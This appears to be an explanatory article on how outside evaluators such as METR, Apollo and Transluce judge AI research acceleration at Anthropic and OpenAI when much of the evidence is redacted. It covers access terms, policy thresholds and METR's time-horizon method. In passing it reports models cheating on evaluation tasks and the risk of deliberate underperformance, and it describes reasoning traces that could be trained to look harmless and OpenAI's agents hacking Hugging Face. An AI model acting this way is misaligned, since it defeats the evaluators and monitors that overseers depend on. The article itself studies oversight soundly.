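# How outside evaluators assess AI research acceleration at frontier labs when part of the evidence is confidential

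## What is being assessed, and why the evidence is confidential

The few companies that train the most capable AI models use those models to help build the next ones. The models write code, run experiments and analyse results alongside the companies' researchers. Several outside organisations try to judge how much this has sped up AI development. They cannot determine this from published material because the companies hold the best evidence (test scores of unreleased models, records of computing power, the accounts of researchers), and an evaluator sees it only if a company agrees.

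The fullest case so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November 2026. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models and assesses their risks. Its staff examined Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for eleven weeks and judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR conceded that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

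### Capability, uplift and acceleration

The claim that AI speeds up AI research can mean several things, and good evidence for one may be poor evidence for another.

Capability is what a model can do when given a research task. Anthropic, for example, asks each new model to make the same piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's original speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, then unreleased, reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. Anthropic reported these figures itself, and nobody audited them. Even if they are accurate, they measure performance on only one well-defined task that can be scored by timing the code. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that current benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks, mainly cover software engineering and neglect other parts of research,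 such as coming up with ideas and choosing among them. They add that it is unclear how far benchmark scores translate into productivity, given the difficulty of fitting AI into real work.

Uplift is how much more a person or team gets done with AI than without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold uplift as one where Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and having no AI assistance but every technical employee doing four hours of work in each hour. That work includes meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding, and the post's author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models helped that much. Most uplift figures measure something narrower or more subjective. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent estimated that AI tools multiplied the value of their work by 1.4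 to 2, and METR gave reasons to be sceptical of the size. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in the code each engineer contributes, but cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

Acceleration is the current rate of capability progress divided by an earlier rate. It describes the company as a whole, and a figure for it is hard to interpret without knowing the measure of progress and the baseline period. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. That is two years' progress in one year, or an acceleration of about 2 as measured by benchmark scores.

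Uplift and acceleration can lie far apart in the same company in the same month. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, while METR's estimate for the company's progress was about 2. A made-up case shows how both could be true. Suppose that AI makes researchers twelve times as fast at the tasks that fill half of a project's time, and changes nothing in the other half, when they wait for experiments to finish or argue about what to try next. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54, of its former time, and the team moves about 1.85 times as fast. (The employees may also simply have overestimated. METR treated their answers as very weak evidence.)

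A reliable measurement of acceleration also doesn't show how much of it AI caused, since a company can speed up because it bought more computing power or its researchers had a good year. METR has therefore published separate research notes on measures of what AI agents can do, on the uplift of Anthropic's researchers, and on whether discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and cybersecurity have come faster.

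### The thresholds that companies have set

The pace of AI progress determines how long people have to prepare for the next model's risks. Chan and colleagues observe that institutions already take years to understand and respond to a new technology, and that faster gains would leave them less prepared. There is also a more immediate reason to measure the pace, because Anthropic and OpenAI have each specified in advance a degree of AI-driven research progress that is supposed to trigger further safety measures.

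Anthropic (2023) first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to its models' capabilities, in September 2023. Version 2.1, published in March 2025, separated two levels of research ability. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the higher level if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling means growth in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in the algorithms. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between early 2018 and early 2024. Two years of growth at that rate in a single year would multiply it by 35 × 35, or roughly a thousand.

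Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, replaced this arithmetic with a plainer phrase: AI would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that the phrase was ambiguous, and version 3.1 (2 April 2026) resolved this. Anthropic explained that it meant "doubling the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities", not "doubling the productivity of researchers". The threshold therefore concerns the pace of AI progress, and a survey in which every researcher claimed to work twice as fast would not show that Anthropic had reached it. Anthropic mentions no change on this point in its notes on versions 3.2 (29 April) and 3.3 (26 May).

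METR's estimate of about 2 looks close to the policy's threshold, but it does not settle the matter either. METR compared the current rate with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy's baseline is 2018 to 2024, and a rate that is double one may not be double the other. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, while the policy covers aggregate capabilities. Finally, the policy concerns a doubling caused by AI, so any speed-up from other causes has to be subtracted. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless concluded, after reading her colleagues' report alongside the policy, that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces her comment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

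Anthropic reached the same verdict within days, by a different route. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the sequence through the company's filings for its planned public share sale. In an amended prospectus, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, in the system card (the safety documentation released with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Still, they show that the threshold's wording leaves considerable room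 for judgement.

OpenAI's counterpart is its *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023, which covers AI self-improvement as well as biological, chemical and cyber risks. The April 2025 version distinguishes two levels, High and Critical. For self-improvement, High is a threshold of uplift, which a model reaches if its effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The Critical threshold is either a capability, namely a "superhuman research-scientist" agent, or an acceleration, namely a generational improvement in models (such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3) in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, kept up for several months. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For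 a Critical model, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. OpenAI (2026) affirmed on 28 May 2026 that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

A company working at twice its former speed would therefore be at or near Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's fivefold test, even allowing for the different baselines. OpenAI's alternative test is harder to apply. The critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for distinguishing a superhuman research scientist from a model that is superhuman in some narrow area, as plenty of software already is.

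### The evaluators

METR began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. In 2023 the team became an independent organisation under Beth Barnes and took its present name, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. KSL reported that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from companies for its evaluations. But companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it free access to models and free tokens, the units they use to measure model use, which METR uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

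METR does not depend on the companies for money, but it needs their consent, and a company that disliked one verdict could decline the next request. Even so, METR's published judgements on Anthropic have been critical. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, the company's periodic account of how dangerous its models are, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion and overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration. In November METR judged that Anthropic's public report of August had understated the acceleration then under way. These judgements show that METR is willing to disagree with the company, but readers cannot tell whether the redacted evidence would have justified an even harsher verdict.

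METR's access differs from one engagement to the next. It evaluated several models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without company involvement, using the same access as any other user. It has often tested OpenAI and Anthropic models by arrangement with the developer. METR (2025) then announced a plan to assess each company as a whole, partly using information requested from the companies, and the Anthropic assessment went furthest in this direction. uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German METR's list of what Anthropic gave it access to: measurements from the main phases of training, the computing power devoted to each phase, benchmark results for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of acceleration, forecasts for future models, and interviews with staff.

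The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, in some cases before their release. Early access to a model does not by itself show how a company's research is progressing. According to the critique of OpenAI's framework, the institute was one of three outside bodies that tested GPT-5.5's cyber capabilities, while other organisations covered biology and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests). The critique objects that OpenAI's system card named no outside evaluator for self-improvement, the only tracked category without one.

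Epoch AI, a research institute, works mainly from public data. It combines published benchmark results into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anyone can check this work, but it provides little information about models that companies have not released. This missing information matters especially for assessing acceleration. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the recent speed-up is visible only when unreleased models are counted.

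### Three states of evidence

How far a reader can trust an assessment depends partly on who has seen the evidence. Some evidence is public, like the benchmark scores of a released model, so the reader can repeat the evaluator's reasoning. Other evidence was seen by the evaluator and then redacted by the company, like most of what METR found informative at Anthropic. A qualified outsider has examined this evidence, and the reader relies on that outsider's competence and candour. The company may also withhold evidence from the evaluator, in which case nobody outside the company has examined it.

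The number of redactions in a report is a poor guide to how thoroughly outsiders scrutinized it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers an Anthropic report that contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But the report relied substantially on non-public evidence: internal suites of research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the models. Anthropic had shared only some of this evidence with METR, in the course of other joint work. The November assessment had many redactions but rested on far more material that an outsider had read.

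Confidential evidence can also become public later. Anthropic wrote a public and a private version of its August 2026 Risk Report, and METR read both. By November, passages of the private version were public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes one in which Anthropic called it plausible that its research acceleration already exceeded a factor of 2.

### The case for secrecy

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, gave two reasons for the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He said that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's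 work harder to check and said that Anthropic was still weighing the decision.

The commercial reason for confidentiality is easy to justify. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports its chief executive Dario Amodei's view that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. With gaps that small, a method that saves a competitor some weeks is worth a great deal. Mathur also reports that Anthropic plans to move more of its research into highly restricted computing environments to protect its algorithmic secrets, so METR's readers are not the only people it keeps this information from.

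The safety reason is harder to assess from outside. It seems plausible, because if a particular technique doubled one company's pace, a description of it could help others do the same. But this is also the information competitors would most like to have, so a company with no interest in safety would make the same deletions. The safety reason is also much stronger for the details of a training method than for a ratio of this year's progress to last year's, from which a rival could learn that going faster is possible but not how to do it.

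Chan and colleagues, who have no trade secrets to protect, also see a case for some confidentiality. They want companies to measure how automated their research is, but accept that commercial sensitivity or individuals' privacy could justify showing certain measurements only to outside auditors or key government decision makers. They suggest confidential reporting systems for governments, possibly with publication of industry-wide aggregates, which would show the public the industry's pace without revealing individual companies' findings.

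## What evaluators may see and what they may publish

Before each assessment begins, the evaluator and the company agree on which systems, data and people the evaluator may consult, what the company may delete from the report, and whether the company can block publication. A company can give an evaluator broad access and still keep strict control over what is published. METR called its access to Anthropic's research data in autumn 2026 unprecedented, but the agreement let Anthropic delete any non-public fact from the report.

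### A pilot with four companies

In early 2026 METR tried out a single assessment procedure with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and in May it published the results as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before answering. Each also supplied non-public information about the model's capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote one public report covering all four.

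None of the companies had a right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made minor edits in response to their comments. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval.

METR also acknowledged weaknesses in the procedure. A company could leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved non-public information for the report, so readers can't tell whether any companies besides the four that finished had started and withdrawn. Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some supporting details were removed without a note. METR said that its need for good working relationships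 had also affected its choices. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

The conclusions in the report's executive summary concern a different risk, not research acceleration, although METR had collected information on the pace of progress from every participant. Publishing an acceleration figure for each company would also have made the kind of comparison METR was trying to avoid.

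### The assessment of Anthropic

The assessment METR published in November covered one company in much greater depth. In the statement that ETV Bharat prints, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says the process began earlier in the year, when Anthropic expected progress to keep accelerating. METR's staff did the work between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to uncutnews, and published the report a week later.

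Anthropic redacted METR's detailed description of the data it had received. METR published a shorter summary in its place, which Mowshowitz reproduces. The data included:

- scores of internal models on benchmarks and on the AECI (Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, which also covers unreleased models), with sample tasks and the amounts that AI agents spent on them;
- historical figures for algorithmic efficiency and for the strength of models in the two main phases of training, which are pretraining (learning from large bodies of data) and reinforcement learning (practising on tasks that earn a score);
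- improvements in how efficiently Anthropic used its computing power and data and ran its finished models;
- the computing power that went into training in many domains;
- headcount, and records attributing progress to specific members of staff;
- internal surveys in which employees estimated their own uplift, broken down by team;
- lines of code and pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) for the whole company and for some research teams;
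- spending over time on running AI agents;
- internal documents on research that AI had contributed autonomously, and Anthropic's own analyses of open questions.

The list covers several possible causes of a speed-up, including hiring, computing power and better algorithms. An evaluator with access only to the models could have measured their progress but would have had little basis for explaining it.

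METR also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff. Their scope was wide but fixed in advance, and it excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a small number of other cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information from METR because it considered the information too sensitive. METR's summary does not identify the excluded topics or the withheld information. These gaps could matter, because more detailed information had already changed METR's understanding of possible bottlenecks in Anthropic's research several times, and further detail might have changed it again. Still, Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR says it received a lot more information from Anthropic than it had expected.

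METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who it believed knew the most about measuring AI-driven acceleration at the company. The two met METR's staff often, collected data, ran analyses and gave feedback on the work. Outsiders could hardly have made sense of the company's records in eleven weeks without this kind of help, but it meant that Anthropic's employees prepared part of the evidence METR used to assess Anthropic.

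METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information in it. The redactions affected METR's numbers as well as its evidence; NDTV reports that they limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of acceleration. Anthropic could also redact non-public information in a companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

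About two weeks earlier, METR had published a review of another part of the same Risk Report, under terms that seem more restrictive. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could redact any part of the text or veto publication altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review. This is probably because the reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report, so their text contained few secrets. If a company does veto a review, the public may never learn that it existed.

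### The dispute over editorial control

While METR was working on the acceleration assessment, Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating terms for embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the companies with almost as much access as employees have. In September, Amodei had written that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

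The private negotiations had gone differently, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report published by The Indian Express. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

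The companies feared that evaluators' staff would take trade secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion was to have company employees observe the embedded teams. Another would have barred evaluators embedded at one company from working at a second company at the same time. If that rule applied to whole organisations, not just to individuals, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and the public would lose an evaluator able to apply the same methods to both.

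Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish. With new firms, it said, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI denied wanting approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. These replies are compatible with much of what Reuters reported. Anthropic confirmed that it kept approval rights over new firms' reports, and OpenAI's denial concerned the full text, which leaves open how much it might redact. Reuters also saw a contract, of a kind already in use, that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without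 the company's consent.

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone spells it out. An investigation at OpenAI that summer gives her point some support. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, examined how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI then redacted non-public information from their report, and they edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback.

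The two nonprofits stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But The Indian Express also reports that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A company's influence therefore extends beyond its redaction rights, because an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may soften a text before the company asks for any changes.

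METR set out its own approach to risk assessment on 14 October. According to a later Reuters report carried by NDTV, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews are incompatible with having company observers present, and an employee may describe the pace of research differently when a colleague is listening. Timely publication matters particularly for acceleration, because an estimate of the current rate goes out of date quickly. METR's fieldwork for the pilot with four companies ended on 16 March and the report came out in May, whereas the Anthropic assessment was published a week after the work ended.

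According to NDTV, METR's proposal asked for openness about redactions rather than an end to them. METR applied this policy in November. Its review of the Risk Report cites the policy as the basis for METR's right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether findings depended significantly on the missing material. More than 200 researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, signed an evaluators' letter that went further, calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

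### Employee-like access at Anthropic

The day after METR set out its approach, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a new arrangement. Anthropic would give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions, rather than make all of its safety-relevant information public. Its reasons for not publishing everything were commercial sensitivity, which McCandlish also cited later, and the danger of helping malicious actors. The company aimed to close the gap between what a company and its evaluators understand about the company's systems.

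Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. It also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The company compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Unlike a bank regulator, however, METR cannot require the company to admit its staff and is there by invitation.

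Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted information. The November assessment began under an earlier agreement, which still governed it and let Anthropic redact any non-public information. McCandlish described that assessment as separate from the embedded evaluators. That is why Anthropic was able to redact METR's report heavily even though METR's embedded team was already in place.

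Accounts of the new terms differ on METR's access to confidential material. NDTV reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits to METR, while CNA reports that Anthropic may redact customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. The difference matters because METR cannot judge the importance of material it has never seen. Both accounts may be accurate if METR's staff sometimes come across off-limits material during other work.

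Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. In the first, evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the second, they receive more information and may publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. In the third, the highest, they have similar publication rights and employee-like access. METR is so far the only evaluator in the third tier.

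SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and broader publication rights afterwards. A trial period is understandable, since a new evaluator may misread or leak the data. But Anthropic decides both whether SecureBio's review is published and whether SecureBio advances to the next tier, so a newcomer with an unfavourable finding has reason to be cautious. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, though the two were still settling terms in October.

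### OpenAI's agreements

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI announced its first agreements, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators may see copies of models saved during training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documentation, and may talk to the researchers responsible. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary accord in which companies had promised independent assessments.

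The four assessments concern alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and the safeguards around models, not research acceleration. METR intends to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and to test the company's monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish what it learns. The terms of these assessments still matter here because they indicate what OpenAI might accept if an evaluator asked to study its pace of research.

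Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published its conditions in the most detail. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing tests that the company uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. OpenAI provides equipment and computing power but pays Transluce nothing. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during the pilot. It will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

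Transluce controls the text of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report in advance and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. The complete findings, including anything redacted from the public report, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's management and hears disputes about access and redactions. Transluce cautions that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it and OpenAI have agreed to aim for a broader assessment in early 2027.

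Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, has a larger engagement with OpenAI. Apollo announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work within the company for four months. It plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them.

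Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This condition protects OpenAI and readers from a misinformed employee's remarks, but it also gives OpenAI a say over evidence it may find awkward.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but judges that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. He also objects that OpenAI cited the White House Accord in its announcement without mentioning that pledge. He hopes the pilots will lead to the fuller arrangement. Transluce's description of its own access supports his reading of the present terms.

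### The terms compared

The table sets out the arrangements whose terms are public in enough detail to compare.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator sees | Off limits | What the company may redact | Who approves publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies, February to March 2026 | Each company's best internal model; information on its use, monitoring and the pace of progress | No exclusions named in the summary | Any non-public information about itself | METR, though a company could withdraw silently beforehand | METR |
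| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | All other internal material | Any part of the review | Anthropic had a veto | Jurkovic and colleagues |
| METR's acceleration assessment of Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal scores, training and compute data, staff surveys, about 15 interviews | Particularly sensitive interview topics; a few items that Anthropic held back | Any non-public information | METR, for its overall conclusions | Mowshowitz |
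| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Systems roughly equivalent to those of internal risk teams | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture | Narrow categories, which METR may publicly dispute | METR | NDTV |
| SecureBio at Anthropic (first tier) | Material for one chapter of the August Risk Report | Matters outside that narrow scope | No separate limit, since Anthropic approves the report | Anthropic | NDTV |
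| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records, staff | Matters outside the agreed scope | Confidential information, but not for being unfavourable | Apollo, with attestation for staff discussions | Mowshowitz |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A few models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts | Any further access that OpenAI declines | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Transluce, but nothing on internal-only models | Transluce |

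These terms would restrict publication of an acceleration finding like METR's in different ways. METR's benchmark evidence depends on models that Anthropic had not released, and under Transluce's agreement an evaluator could not publish such results in any form. Under Apollo's, an evaluator could publish researchers' accounts of their own uplift only with OpenAI's attestation or independent confirmation, and an employee's private estimate is hard for an outsider to confirm.

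The embedded arrangement at Anthropic looks the most favourable, but much depends on how the company defines its redaction categories. Records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency are highly relevant to how fast research is moving, while customer data and legal advice have little bearing on it. In its announcement, Anthropic gave compute and training information as examples of what it could not share publicly. METR's embedded team could publish much of the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed in November if those records fall outside the permitted redaction categories. But if Anthropic can redact them as details of model architecture, or under some further category, the public might see little more than before.

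No report from METR's embedded team had appeared by the start of December 2026. Apollo's four-month engagement at OpenAI had been announced only two weeks earlier, and Transluce's staff were due to arrive there that month. Nobody outside Anthropic has yet seen its narrower redaction rules applied to a finished report.

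## Tests that evaluators run on the models themselves

An evaluator depends least on a company's goodwill when it tests a model already on sale, since anyone can give such a model tasks and score the results. METR's best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kwa, West and colleagues proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because the real-world meaning of ordinary benchmark scores was unclear. They estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

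### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish the tasks as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four counts as two hours long. The professionals don't know the project beforehand, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. An experienced member of the team would probably finish sooner.

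METR then gives the model the same tasks. It connects the model to a scaffold, software that supplies tools and manages the model's steps, and adjusts the scaffold using a small set of practice tasks. The model then makes six independent attempts at each task in a larger test set, and a program scores them. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human readers to look for cheating in the attempts, and several reviewers decide whether to change a suspicious score.

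Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. In symbols, the chance p that the model completes a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h/t)))

where h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply the curve falls. METR looks for the h and b that best fit the model's successes and failures. If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, h/t is 1, its logarithm is 0, and p is one half. Take a made-up model with h = 4 hours and b = 0.6. The formula gives it a 65% chance at a two-hour task and a 35% chance at an eight-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is only about 48 minutes.

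A two-hour time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work without help. AI agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success can also vary widely among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

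### What outsiders can repeat

METR publishes its analysis code and the recorded results, so anyone can redo the curve-fitting. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reproduces METR's chart from the public data, using a variant of the method in which all models share one slope. It then fits new models to the same data to examine how useful the measure is.

Another reanalysis, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), counts how many of the human times in METR's current suite of 228 tasks were measured rather than estimated. The suite has 66 software actions that take less than a minute and 162 longer tasks. The longer tasks come from HCAST (157 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning) and RE-Bench (five research-engineering problems). METR measured human times for only 96 of these 162 tasks and relies on estimates for the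 rest, so an outsider who recomputes the curve also relies on those estimates.

METR keeps some tasks private, so outsiders cannot run the same test on a new model or judge whether METR scored an answer fairly. When it tests open-source models on these tasks, METR uses only hosting services that retain no data, presumably to keep the tasks out of future training sets. METR has also used the raw reasoning of OpenAI's models to look for cheating, but the public cannot read that reasoning.

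Unreleased models are harder still for outsiders to assess. METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR trusts the estimate. It warns readers not to treat its chart of time horizons as a complete record of the most capable models. The chart therefore lags behind the models that companies use in their own research.

### GPT-5 and the assurance checklist

The August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 was an early case of METR combining test scores with information from the company. A low score can mean that a model is weak or that it deliberately did worse than it could. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating.

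METR had some experimental support for this method from separate work, in which it gave models questions they could answer only by using a clue. When a model had to reason step by step to use the clue, its written reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that use. But the method works only if a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing. A developer could make the reasoning misleading by training the model to produce reasoning that looks harmless, and an outsider who sees only the finished model may be unable to tell.

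OpenAI therefore answered an "assurance checklist" from METR. The answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities and monitoring results were not misleading. But they were still the company's own statements, and METR could not have confirmed them by running more tasks. METR's conclusion also went beyond GPT-5. As METR later summarised it, further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create risks through automated AI research or through models copying themselves and operating outside human control. Evaluators cannot establish this about a model's successors by testing that model unless they also know something about how the developer builds them.

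OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions in reply to a reader: further details and specific wording of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on 1 August. He wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers could therefore see METR's verdict but could not fully examine OpenAI's answers, the evidence they were least likely to find elsewhere.

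METR had attached a note on independence to the report, and Sato repeated its main point, that the report was not meant as robust formal oversight. In November 2025, METR attached a similar note to its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's next model for long coding tasks, disclosing that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It considered the model a low-risk step from GPT-5, partly because it believed OpenAI had made no changes to the architecture or training incentives that would alter the risk.

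### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

By June 2026 METR could no longer get a usable time horizon from its tests of a leading OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) had access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, and OpenAI updated its answers to key claims from the questionnaire METR had used in its pilot with four companies. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold.

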